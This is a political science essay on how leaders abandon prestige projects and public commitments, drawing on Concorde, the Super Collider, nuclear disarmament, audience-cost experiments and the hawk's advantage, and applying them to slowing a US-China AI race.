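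Britain and France agreed to share the work, costs and sales of Concorde equally. They signed a formal treaty with no break clause that would let either country leave at a set point. When an official asked the aviation minister, Peter Thorneycroft, about this, he replied that one couldn't start something so big with the French by assuming that one would stop. *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) concludes that political and technological motives outweighed economic ones in both countries.

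In October 1964 a new Labour government, facing an economic crisis, announced cuts to "prestige projects" and said it wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently, though it had already decided to withdraw. Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, learned of the decision on his third day in the job and had to go to Paris to explain it. France refused to let Britain withdraw.

Britain seems to have had trouble leaving the Concorde project because of what its treaty with France left out. In Hansard (1964), the official record of Parliament, Jenkins said that the treaty set no compensation for a country that withdrew, so Britain couldn't pay an agreed sum and leave. France could sue at the International Court of Justice, and the government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200 million in damages, more than the entire original estimate for the aircraft. In January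 1965 the government gave in and stayed in the project. Tony Benn, a later minister responsible for Concorde, instead pointed to a "no-cancellation" clause, which he said Macmillan had insisted on because he didn't trust the French to continue, according to FlightGlobal.

Britain may have given in too early. Jenkins later heard from senior sources that France had been about to accept cancellation, and he thought that if Britain had raised the matter privately, "a quiet funeral could almost certainly have been arranged". Handel Davies, a British official who had dealt with his French counterparts, was sure they would have gone to court, though he couldn't speak for their ministers. If Jenkins was right, announcing the decision publicly turned a commercial question into one of French national honour.

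Concorde eventually cost British taxpayers about £880 million, more than four times the damages that the lawyers had feared Britain would owe for leaving the project. Inflation accounts for part of the difference. The government could not have known the final cost in 1964, but the estimate it compared with those damages turned out to be far too low.

Jobs then made it harder to leave. In March 1969 the attorney general put the chance of "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty, according to *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), a post on a British government history blog. Benn, whose constituency was in Bristol, reminded the cabinet that 16,000 people were building the aircraft, half of them in that city. The government chose to slow spending and postpone the decision.

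In July 1974, France and Britain agreed to finish the 16 Concordes already under way and build no more. They had agreed in 1968 on what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances, and by early 1974 their officials had concluded that the market for the aircraft had almost disappeared. Airlines had once reserved 74, but only British Airways and Air France took any, and they got theirs almost free.

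### The Super Collider

In 1987 President Ronald Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, a 54-mile underground ring in Texas for smashing protons together to study the origins of matter. He said the United States must keep "the leading edge in science and technology", according to the television station KIII. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that physicists had proposed the machine and that local politicians looked forward to 15,000 jobs.

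The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rose from a little over $4 billion to almost $11 billion. *Looking Back* (American Institute of Physics, 1993) reports that in 1989 a senior Energy Department official said the government would build it for $5.9 billion or not at all. The project continued after the estimate passed that limit, but each increase gave opponents in Congress a new argument, as did poor accounting and a lack of foreign money.

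In June 1993 the House voted 280–150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider. The Senate wanted to keep it, so the House voted again in October, this time by 282 to 143, and the Senate gave way. The government had spent about $2 billion on the collider and set aside another $640 million, mostly to shut it down. Of the 113 new House members who voted in October, 81 opposed the collider. Many of them had won their seats by promising to cut spending.

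The end of the Cold War probably also weakened the case for the collider, since there was no longer a Soviet rival to impress. But AIP didn't list this among the reasons at the time, and gave more weight to the budget deficit. America still had a scientific competitor in CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which later built its own large collider and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Few voters cared that Congress had given up a lead in physics.

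President Clinton signed the cancellation of the super collider and called it "a serious loss" for science, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). He hadn't fought very hard for the collider, which his Republican predecessors had promoted and which would have benefited a state with two Republican senators. AIP observed that nobody seemed to consider its end a defeat for him.

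The International Space Station had many of the same problems as the Superconducting Super Collider but survived in the House by a single vote in June 1993, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). The station supported more jobs in more places. A spokesman for the collider complained that his project was big enough to be noticed but too small for its jobs to protect it.

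### Nuclear weapons and domestic politics

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because giving them up may put a country in danger. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) compares three explanations for why countries want them. In Sagan's security model, a country builds the bomb to deter a foreign threat. In his domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians want it for their own purposes and use foreign threats to justify it. In his norms model, the bomb is a symbol that a modern or powerful country is expected to have.

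India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, is his main example of domestic politics. China had tested a bomb ten years earlier, but India had not rushed to respond. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was very unpopular when she approved the test, and she didn't consult the armed forces about how they might use the weapon. Afterwards her support rose by a third, and 90% of those who had heard of the test said they were proud of it. The test wasn't the only reason for the rise, since she had also just broken a railway strike. The gain didn't last, and she lost the 1977 election.

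South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk said in 1993 that the country had built six bombs because of a Soviet threat, especially after Cuban troops arrived in neighbouring Angola in 1975. But Sagan points out that research began in 1971 and the government approved the first devices in 1974. The nuclear and mining industries had promoted the programme, partly to raise their standing among foreign scientists and partly to use nuclear explosions in mining. The first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver.

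De Klerk asked how to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons as soon as he became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government burned the programme's records before telling the public that the weapons had existed. Sagan thinks it feared leaving the weapons to a future government led by the African National Congress, the main black opposition party.

The timing doesn't rule out the security explanation, however. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, so the threat was already shrinking when de Klerk took office. In a later critique of Sagan, Farago accepts that domestic politics and norms matter but argues that security concerns were also present in South Africa, India and Sagan's other cases. Both motives probably contributed. Secrecy also made the decision easier, because de Klerk didn't have to break a public promise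 or disappoint voters who were proud of the program.

Ukraine publicly gave up the more than 4,000 nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union in 1991. Support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993, but in 1994 parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. America had offered money and threatened economic penalties. Officials also argued that joining would improve Ukraine's standing, since the newest countries seeking the bomb were outcasts such as North Korea and Iraq. The decision seemed to have few political drawbacks in 1994, but it looks much more damaging now that Russia has invaded Ukraine.

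### What the exits had in common

| Project | Commitment | Exit | Who ended it | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | National building programmes, including Britain's eight ships of 1909 | Shared limits in 1922 | Governments together, with strong support in the US Senate | Little in America, but severe in Japan after a later treaty |
| American supersonic airliner | Kennedy's promise of 1963 | Loss of funding in 1971 | Congress, against Nixon's wishes | A defeat for Nixon, who was re-elected easily |
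| Concorde | Treaty of 1962 | Failed in 1964; limited to 16 aircraft in 1974 | Britain and France together | A quarrel with France in 1964 |
| Super Collider | Reagan's approval in 1987 | Cancellation in 1993 | Congress, against Clinton's wishes | Almost none for Clinton |
| South African bomb | Secret approval in 1974 | Dismantling from 1989 | A new president | Little, since the public didn't know |

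None of these projects ended because the leader who started it changed his mind. A new leader can blame the old one, and a president can say he tried to save a project that Congress canceled. This suggests that Trump's successor could drop a promise to win the AI race more easily than Trump himself could.

A leader who wants to leave a project also benefits from acting before many people depend on it. Labour might have left Concorde cheaply in its first weeks in office if it had approached France more tactfully. By 1969, Labour had to consider thousands of workers as well as the treaty.

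These cases are well-known projects that somebody stopped or tried to stop, not a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. They probably also make stopping look safer than it is, because a leader who expects voters to punish him for ending a project will usually keep it going, and it won't appear on this list. Nobody measured how many supporters these politicians lost by stopping, and Nixon's 1972 landslide shows only that other things mattered more.

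### Why states buy prestige

Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* compares some government projects to Veblen goods, which are luxuries, such as some expensive watches, for which demand rises with price. Gilady argues that countries buy space programmes and unnecessary weapons to show that they can afford what others can't. On this view, pointing out that a project is wasteful may not discourage a government.

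That explains why Eisenhower's and Kennedy's advisers could agree that a Moon landing would be enormously expensive and still disagree about whether to attempt one. It explains the end of the Super Collider less well, since support in Congress fell as the price rose. A high price may impress foreigners but annoy taxpayers, and a legislature that answers to taxpayers is then likely to lose interest before the president does.

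*Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (Musgrave and Nexon, 2018) puts more weight on insecurity about status. It compares Apollo with the huge fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent across the Indian Ocean in the early 15th century, and argues that powerful states spend heavily on such displays when they worry that others doubt their right to lead. The Yongle emperor, who sent out the first fleets, had seized the throne from his nephew, and Kennedy had just watched the Soviet Union put the first human in space.

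If Musgrave and Nexon are right, governments should lose interest in a display once their status feels secure. The Super Collider fits this, because Congress ended it soon after America won the Cold War. The supersonic airliner doesn't fit as well, since Congress cancelled it while Concorde and a Soviet rival were flying. Musgrave and Nexon also chose two cases that suit their theory, so neither is a severe test of it.

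Prestige projects may not impress other countries. *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017), by the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, argues that policymakers mistake their own pride for evidence of what foreigners think. Foreign governments also have reasons to explain such achievements away. If Mercer is right, prestige is mainly a domestic benefit, because the pride is real even if it brings no influence abroad. The Indian poll after the 1974 test fits his argument well.

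A leader could leave a race more easily by offering voters something else to be proud of. Hughes did this in 1921, when he made scrapping battleships look like American leadership. A president could present an AI agreement the same way, but that would replace only the prestige of AI, not its profits or military uses.

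## What does a leader lose by going back on a promise?

In survey experiments, a president who threatens another country and then backs down loses more domestic support than one who never made the threat. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost, and the term covers any public commitment that a leader makes and then fails to keep. Scholars who study real crises have found few leaders who clearly lost support this way. Trump would probably lose little support for breaking his promise to win the AI race, because the promise is so vague that hardly anyone could prove he had broken it. He would have more to fear from voters who thought he was letting China win, and from companies that had invested because of his policies.

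### Why a penalty can be useful

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) uses audience costs to explain how a government can convince a rival that it is serious. In a crisis, a leader wants the rival to believe he will fight whether or not he is bluffing, so words alone prove little. But if his own public will punish him for backing down, bluffing becomes risky, and the rival has some reason to believe him.

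Suppose a leader wants a disputed island worth 10 points to him but would never fight for it. If he threatens war and then backs down, he loses 8 points at home. He gains from bluffing, on average, only if the chance that the rival gives in is above 8/(10 + 8), or about 44%. If he would lose 40 points by backing down, that chance would have to be above 80%. With no penalty, he could bluff every time, and the rival would learn nothing from his threats.

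The same penalty can push a leader into a war he would otherwise avoid. Suppose a second leader thinks a war would be 5 points worse than giving up the island. If he has said nothing, he gives it up. But if he has threatened war, the penalty makes giving it up 8 points worse than before, so he fights. When leaders on both sides make such threats before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up at war over an island that neither thought was worth fighting for.

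In Fearon's model, the penalty for backing down grows the longer a public confrontation lasts. He concluded that the leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Military strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both sides took it into account beforehand. He also expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships, since voters can remove a leader.

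A promise to win the AI race differs from the threats in this model, which come with a demand that the rival can meet to end the dispute. "America is going to win" demands nothing of China, so Beijing would have no way to satisfy Trump even if it believed him. Such promises could still trap both leaders. If Trump and Xi would each lose support by slowing down first, both might keep racing after they would rather stop.

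### What happens when a president backs down

Fearon assumed that the public punishes leaders who back down. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by surveying more than 1,100 American adults. All respondents read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he said American forces would push the invaders back if the attack continued, but he never sent them. Both versions ended with the invaders in control, so only the broken threat could explain a difference in the answers.

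Disapproval of the president was about 16 points higher when he had made a threat and backed down than when he had made no threat. This is much larger than most rally effects researchers have found, so a president who threatened a rival to raise his approval and then backed down could easily end up less popular than he began.

Tomz also tested whether the penalty for backing down grows as a president escalates, as Fearon's model assumes. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) reports that Tomz found a larger penalty when the president backed down after fighting had begun, but not when the president had only added a display of force to a verbal threat. Trager and Vavreck found that presidents can also make the penalty larger or smaller by how they phrase a threat, which lets them choose roughly how much to risk.

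In an experiment that Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran between Trump's election in 2016 and his inauguration, Republicans and Democrats punished him about equally for backing down from a threat, so party loyalty did not seem to protect him (*Is There a Trump Effect?*, 2019). He had not yet governed, though, and his supporters have since had ten years to get used to his changes of mind.

### Two reasons to punish a leader

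Some people who disapprove of an empty threat dislike the president's inconsistency, while others never wanted him to threaten anyone. Tomz's two groups can't separate these reasons, because the president who made an empty threat was both inconsistent and belligerent, and the one who stayed out was neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated them by adding a president who carries out his threat, and so is belligerent but consistent.

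Let S be approval of the president who stays out, F approval of the one who threatens and follows through, and B approval of the one who threatens and backs down. The whole audience cost then splits into two parts:

S − B = (S − F) + (F − B)

The first part is the penalty for belligerence and the second is the penalty for inconsistency. Suppose 50% of people approve of a president who stays out, 43% approve of one who makes a threat and follows through, and 34% approve of one who makes a threat and backs down. These figures are invented, but the gap between the first and the last is the same 16 points that Tomz found. Seven of those points are for making the threat and nine are for not keeping to it. Someone who looked only at the total would think that people cared almost twice as much about consistency as they do.

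Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that the penalties depend heavily on whose support the leader needs. Hawks, who favour using force, mainly object to backing down, while doves mainly object to the threat itself. For example, if 60% of doves approved of a president who stayed out, 30% of one who made a threat and followed through, and 35% of one who made a threat and backed down, threatening and then backing down would lose him 25 points compared with staying out. But once he had made the threat, he would do five points better by backing down than by following through.

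A leader who has already made his promise can't recover the first penalty by keeping his word, so he only has to compare F with B. The gap between them also reflects whether people like the policy itself, since following through means going to war in one case and racing to develop AI in the other. If most Americans think AI is developing too fast, a president might lose less by slowing down than by carrying on, even though some would call him inconsistent.

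### Acceptable excuses

A leader can reduce the penalty for going back on a promise by giving a good reason. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that Americans punished a president much less for abandoning a threat if he said new information had changed his mind. This makes sense if people treat inconsistency as a sign of incompetence, since a competent leader should change course when the facts change.

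New information about AI could come from an accident, a failed safety test, or intelligence showing that China isn't racing for the system America fears. But it has to look new, and Trump publicly dismissed warnings about AI in September 2026, so he couldn't easily present the same warnings as a discovery a few months later. Voters also can't check classified evidence. Participants in the experiments only had to read that the information existed, but a real president's opponents might say he had invented it.

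The direction of the reversal may matter too. In 2015 Jack Levy and colleagues compared presidents who abandoned a threat with presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. Both lost support, but those who abandoned a threat lost more. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

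If the newer result also holds for AI, voters would punish a president for promising to race and then slowing down, but not for promising restraint and then racing. That would make agreements harder to reach, because Beijing would have little reason to trust an American promise of restraint and would want inspections or some other means of enforcement.

### Do real leaders pay?

Participants in the experiments learn exactly what the leader said and that he failed to do it. Real leaders rarely make a broken promise so easy to identify. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iranian hostage crisis, and found hardly any.

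Leaders avoid clear threats. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case of a leader using a threat to create a commitment he didn't already have. Leaders who issued plain ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight. The others warned of unspecified "grave consequences", or left loopholes, as the Eisenhower administration did when it promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing".

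A leader who has left himself a loophole has many ways to back down. He can say that the rival did something slightly different from what he had warned against, or that it conceded on another issue. He can claim to have carried out the threat through a minor measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, or say that he will respond later by spending more on defence.

Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader's actions matched his words. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few leaders who were punished faced publics that were already hawkish and had often pressed for the threat. Those publics would probably have been angry at a weak response even if the leader had never threatened anything.

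According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion after finding no evidence of audience costs in a dozen crises between great powers.

Trump's trade policy is a more recent puzzle for the theory. Casler and Clark (2021), in *Trade Rage*, describe how he threatened to raise tariffs on Chinese goods, announced a delay on 1 December 2018, and by late February 2019 had extended the new deadline indefinitely. He kept making such threats in public, even though the theory predicts that he would lose approval each time he backed down. He eventually carried out the threat, raising the tariffs in May 2019.

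Defenders of the theory reasonably reply to the historians that leaders who expect to be punished for empty threats will avoid making them, so the penalty will rarely appear in the record even though it influences what leaders say. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, try to address this problem by building a mathematical model of how crises escalate and estimating which audience costs would best explain the disputes that countries had. Their estimates suggest that audience costs do commit leaders to a course, and that they can encourage disputes. But these estimates depend on how accurate the model is, whereas Snyder and Borghard read what leaders and their critics said at the time.

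Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco argue that a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last. Similarly, a president might accept criticism for signing an AI agreement that would hold for twenty years, but he would have much less reason to if he expected China to leave it within a year.

### Is it about the country's reputation?

Scholars disagree about why people mind empty threats. The usual explanation is that an empty threat damages the country's reputation, so rivals won't believe the next one. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) tested this by telling some Americans about a foreign leader, rather than an American president, who backed down. Americans have no reason to protect another country's reputation, so if reputation were the reason, the penalty for backing down should have disappeared.

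The penalty for backing down from a threat was smaller when Americans judged foreign leaders, but it did not disappear. It shrank because Americans thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out of the crisis, which narrowed the gap between them and those who backed down. The reputation theory doesn't predict this. Americans disapproved of leaders who retreated whichever country they led, so they seem to be judging competence, at least in part.

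If voters care more about results than consistency, a president who slows the AI race after promising to win it should worry more about a bad outcome than about breaking his promise. Voters who see American companies prosper after an agreement to slow down may conclude that he handled it well. If China pulls ahead, they may conclude that he handled it badly, even if he had never promised to win.

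### Can China's leaders back down?

Even without voters to answer to, an autocrat can face crowds in the street, or officials and officers who might combine to remove him. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that Beijing can use crowds to show a rival that it is serious. Protests are dangerous for an authoritarian government because they can turn against it and are difficult to suppress once they have grown. Allowing them therefore shows that the government would find it hard to give way, while stopping them early shows that it wants to settle.

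In 1999 China let students protest outside American diplomatic buildings after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 it prevented protests after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the two governments settled that dispute within days.

Foreign experts treat public anger in China as a signal of resolve. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Andrew Chubb presented experts across the Indo-Pacific with a hypothetical crisis. When China handled it privately, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After reading about Chinese public opinion, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. But the publicity also tended to make the experts favour a military response and standing firm over caution and compromise. A government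 that stirs up public anger may therefore convince a rival of its resolve without winning any concessions.

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe report two survey experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented scenario, and the other reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened force, which looks like an ordinary audience cost. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not act on. Approval also rose when the government justified its current restraint by pointing to future success.

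So the same public may punish a leader for an empty threat that is precise and reward the leader for one that is vague. The vague threat is the closest any of these experiments comes to a slogan about winning a technology race, and the result suggests that such a slogan can help a leader who never acts on it. Chinese respondents may be cautious about criticising their government, but that can't easily explain why they objected to one kind of empty threat and not the other.

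*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) reports a 2015 survey experiment in which Chinese citizens read about a hypothetical conflict with Japan and then about different ways their leaders might avoid a fight. Four of these seemed to make the public less warlike: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation, and emphasising what a war would do to the economy. An American military threat may instead make the public more hostile, which would leave Chinese leaders less room to compromise.

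Each excuse has a rough equivalent in AI. Xi could accept limits on the most powerful systems while promising more factory robots, or could present an agreement as a Chinese proposal to the United Nations. He could also say that spending the money elsewhere would do more for growth. The finding about American threats suggests that if Trump presented an agreement as something he had forced China to accept, he might please his own supporters but make it harder for Xi to sign.

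However, a territorial dispute with Japan stirs memories of invasion and war, and few Chinese people are likely to feel as strongly about whose language model is better. Xi would probably find it easier to slow down in AI than to give up an island. He also has to consider generals and Party officials, and none of these surveys measured what they would accept.

### How would anyone know that the promise was broken?

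A leader loses support for breaking a promise only if the audience remembers the promise, can see that he broke it, and minds. It would be hard to see whether Trump had broken his promise to win the AI race, because nobody has settled what winning means. A single test result could show that a president had broken a more specific promise, such as keeping American models six months ahead of China's until 2030. Many Americans also told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they weren't sure which country's AI was more advanced.

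A leader who had promised to win the AI race could slow down and still declare victory, using whichever of his advisers' measures looked best at the time. He could also use the loopholes that Snyder and Borghard describe, for example by claiming that China had made concessions that removed the danger, or that a pause for safety was itself part of winning.

However, a threat convinces a rival only if the leader would suffer for dropping it, so Beijing can learn very little about what Trump will do from a vague promise that he can drop painlessly. A president who mainly wanted to impress China would have done better to promise something specific, which is some evidence that the promise was meant for an audience at home. The evidence isn't strong, because leaders also keep serious military threats vague to avoid being dragged into wars they don't want.

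A vague promise doesn't protect a leader from the charge of weakness either. In September 2026, Chuck Schumer accused Trump of handing China the technology it needed to win, not of breaking his word. That accusation would have been just as damaging if Trump had never promised anything. Snyder and Borghard make the same point about military crises, where people care about national honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat. Kennedy's offer to share the Moon landing kept to the exact words of his promise, but members of Congress still treated it as a retreat.

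Accusations of weakness hurt some leaders more than others, since a reputation for toughness helps a leader who seeks agreement with a rival. The damage also depends on who is ahead at the time. A president who slows down while American models are clearly ahead can call it confidence, but if he does so the week after a Chinese company releases the best model in the world, people will remember his promise without his opponents bringing it up.

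Voters' preferences are mixed. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, Change Research found that a majority supported stricter AI rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and that a majority also wanted to keep America's lead. A president who slowed down would give these voters one thing they wanted but risk the other. If Snyder and Borghard are right that people judge the policy more than the broken promise, the president's support would depend mostly on which of the two voters considered more urgent at the time.

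### Who could still hold him to it

Investors can tell when a president has turned against them, even if nobody has defined what winning the AI race means. A company with a half-built data centre can calculate what it would lose if the government delayed its permits or limited the size of the models it could train. The biggest American cloud companies planned much of their spending on the assumption that the federal government would help them build.

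Strictly speaking, most of this would not be an audience cost, because the companies would lose the money under the new policy whatever Trump had said in 2025. His promise matters indirectly because it encouraged them to invest, and the more they invest, the more they have to lose. The cost of stopping therefore rises with time, as in Fearon's model, but it rises because companies build more and sign more contracts, rather than because the leader would face more public embarrassment.

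These companies can hurt a president by moving their donations, blaming him for falling share prices, or delaying projects he wants to take credit for. The 2026 midterms suggest that their donations don't reliably win elections. Share prices are probably the greater danger, because Trump often cites them as proof of his success and millions of Americans hold technology shares in their pensions.

Jobs give him less reason to keep the promise than they gave the politicians who defended Concorde or Apollo. Most of the work on a data centre ends when the building is finished, and many of the places that would get the jobs have voted to keep data centres out. Builders and electricians would still notice if the work stopped, and some of them live in states that a Republican needs to win.

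A slowdown that restricted chip exports would also hurt foreign partners. The Emirates and the allies that Trump has urged to build on American technology would have good reason to complain that Washington had misled them. But an agreement that limited only the training of the most powerful new models would not affect most of their purchases.

A leader's losses therefore depend more on how he de-escalates than on the broken promise itself. Trump could stop talking about AI dominance and lose almost nothing. A safety rule that applied to a few companies would annoy them. A limit on computing power would threaten nearly everyone who had invested expecting growth, and they would fight it even if the public had forgotten what he said in July 2025.

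### Experiments on AI itself

Nearly all the research on audience costs concerns threats of military force, where backing down lets an invader keep a country or a rival keep an island. Slowing an AI race involves no such moment of defeat. *To War or Not to War* (2025), an article on Japan, also points out that many of the experiments rely on Americans with no personal connection to the dispute. People may care more, or differently, about a technology they use every day.

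A direct test would need three groups. One would read about a president who never promised to win the AI race and accepts limits on AI, a second about one who promised to win and keeps racing, and a third about one who promised to win but accepts the limits. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments measure what people want from AI policy, which Snyder and Borghard think matters most.

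In the largest of these, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one changed people's choices.

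People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). The proposals' other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Respondents in the United States had among the strongest preferences for safety. The preference was weaker in China, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

International rules were less popular in the United States and China, the two countries that would have to agree on them. Americans had no clear preference between international and national regulation, and the Chinese preferred national rules, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international ones. An American president could therefore expect support for an AI agreement for making AI safer, but not for being international. Xi might do better to present limits as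 China's own decision.

Across the seven countries combined, international rules were more popular for AI in warfare than for AI at work or in policing, which is mildly encouraging for military agreements. But educated, well-paid professionals and managers cared less about safety relative to innovation than other people did, and a leader is likely to meet far more of them than other people.

None of Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals mentioned a broken promise or a rival who might pull ahead. In an older American experiment that did include a rival, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers asked people whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. Before answering, some people read a nationalist message about staying ahead, some a warning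 that an arms race could lead to catastrophe, and some an appeal to common humanity. Most people agreed about equally with investing and cooperating, apparently seeing no conflict between the two.

Only the warning about an arms race changed many minds. It reduced support for more military investment by 27% and made people more likely to see the two aims as alternatives. A president who wanted to slow down might therefore do better to warn about the race than to talk about friendship with China. But people read these messages in 2018, when few of them had used a chatbot and relations with China were less hostile, and they saw no opposing arguments.

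Fear of AI can also push people towards racing. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and found that those who saw AI as risky supported its military use somewhat more, the opposite of what they had expected. An ordinary survey can't show that fear caused the support, but Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own country must have. Support was lowest in every country for weapons that kill without human control. A leader looking for a first limit that voters would accept could start with these weapons, since few people in any of the nine countries would think he had given up something they wanted.

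## Which leaders can reconcile with a rival and keep support?

A leader with a tough record usually loses less support by making peace with a rival than a conciliatory leader does. In one American experiment, a president's friendly gesture towards China raised disapproval of him by 12 points if he had a tough reputation and by 35 points if he had a conciliatory one. Conciliatory presidents can still get agreements through the Senate, but they often have to offer military spending in exchange for votes.

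### Why it took Nixon

In 1972 President Richard Nixon, who had made his name as an anti-communist, went to Beijing and began to repair relations with China. The visit was popular at home, and people have said ever since that only Nixon could go to China. Researchers have found that hawks, who favour confrontation, lose less support than doves, who favour compromise, when they seek an agreement with a rival, a pattern called the hawk's advantage.

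One explanation is that voters take a hawk's approval as evidence that a deal is sound. Goldfien (2025) sets out the argument in *To Agree or Not to Agree*: a president has secret intelligence and expert advice that voters lack, so voters have to judge a deal partly by who recommends it. Suppose half of all possible deals are safe, and that a hawk signs 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the dangerous ones, while a dove signs 95% of the safe ones and 70% of the dangerous ones. A deal signed by the hawk then has a 90% chance of being safe, compared with about 58% for one signed by the dove, even though both may have read the same intelligence.

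The other explanation is that negotiating changes how voters see the leader. Voters may worry that a hawk will start a war, and negotiating makes him look more moderate. A dove who negotiates confirms the suspicion that he is soft. Negotiating could therefore help a hawk even if voters learned nothing about the deal he signed.

Foreign leaders can see the advantage too. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred dealing with people on the right, because they could do what the left only talked about.

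### A friendly gesture in the Arctic

Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the saying on 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Everyone read about an imaginary president in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. The researchers randomly varied the president's party and whether he was a hawk or a dove. In half the versions he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and in the other half he changed nothing.

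The gesture raised disapproval whoever made it, but by 23 points less for the hawk. Both explanations seem to be right. People were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and they were more likely to see him as a moderate.

Mattes and Weeks then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost significantly more. If China responded in a friendly way, the dove still lost support but the hawk gained it, the only case in which a president became more popular.

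A hawk who seeks peace with a rival can gain or lose support, while a dove who does so loses support whether or not the attempt succeeds. Suppose success would raise the hawk's approval by 5 points and failure would lower it by 20. On average, he would gain only if the chance of success was above 80%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that even a hawk who cared only about approval should be fairly sure that the rival will accept before he makes an offer.

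The experiment varied the president's party separately from his reputation, so the advantage can't just be a preference for Republicans. But the president in the experiment withdrew his troops before China had done anything, which is about the riskiest way to begin. Either kind of president might lose less support over an AI agreement under which both countries accepted limits on the same day.

### What a conciliatory president pays

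A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president usually has to win over some senators who distrust the rival. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that a dove can do this, but at a higher price than a hawk. In their model, a politician's satisfaction with the level of military spending is

(1 − m) + g · m/(m + r)

where m is the share of resources that his country spends on its military, r is the rival's share, and g is how much he cares about winning whatever the two countries are competing for. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the value to him of his country's share of the prize. Hawks have a high g.

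Suppose both countries spend 25% and are discussing a cut to 15%. Take a hawk with a g of 1.44 and a dove with a g of 0.49. If both countries cut, both politicians are better off, since each country saves money and neither falls behind. If the rival cheats and only America cuts, the hawk's satisfaction falls from 1.47 to 1.39, but the dove's rises from 1.00 to 1.03 because he wanted to spend less anyway. The dove would therefore sign even if he expected the rival to cheat, so senators who know this have good reason to doubt him.

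Some senators look to a colleague who understands defence and would reject a dangerous treaty. That colleague can demand concessions from the president in return for an endorsement, usually military spending that the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can still learn something from the endorsement even if they know about the concessions, because the colleague would have demanded more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

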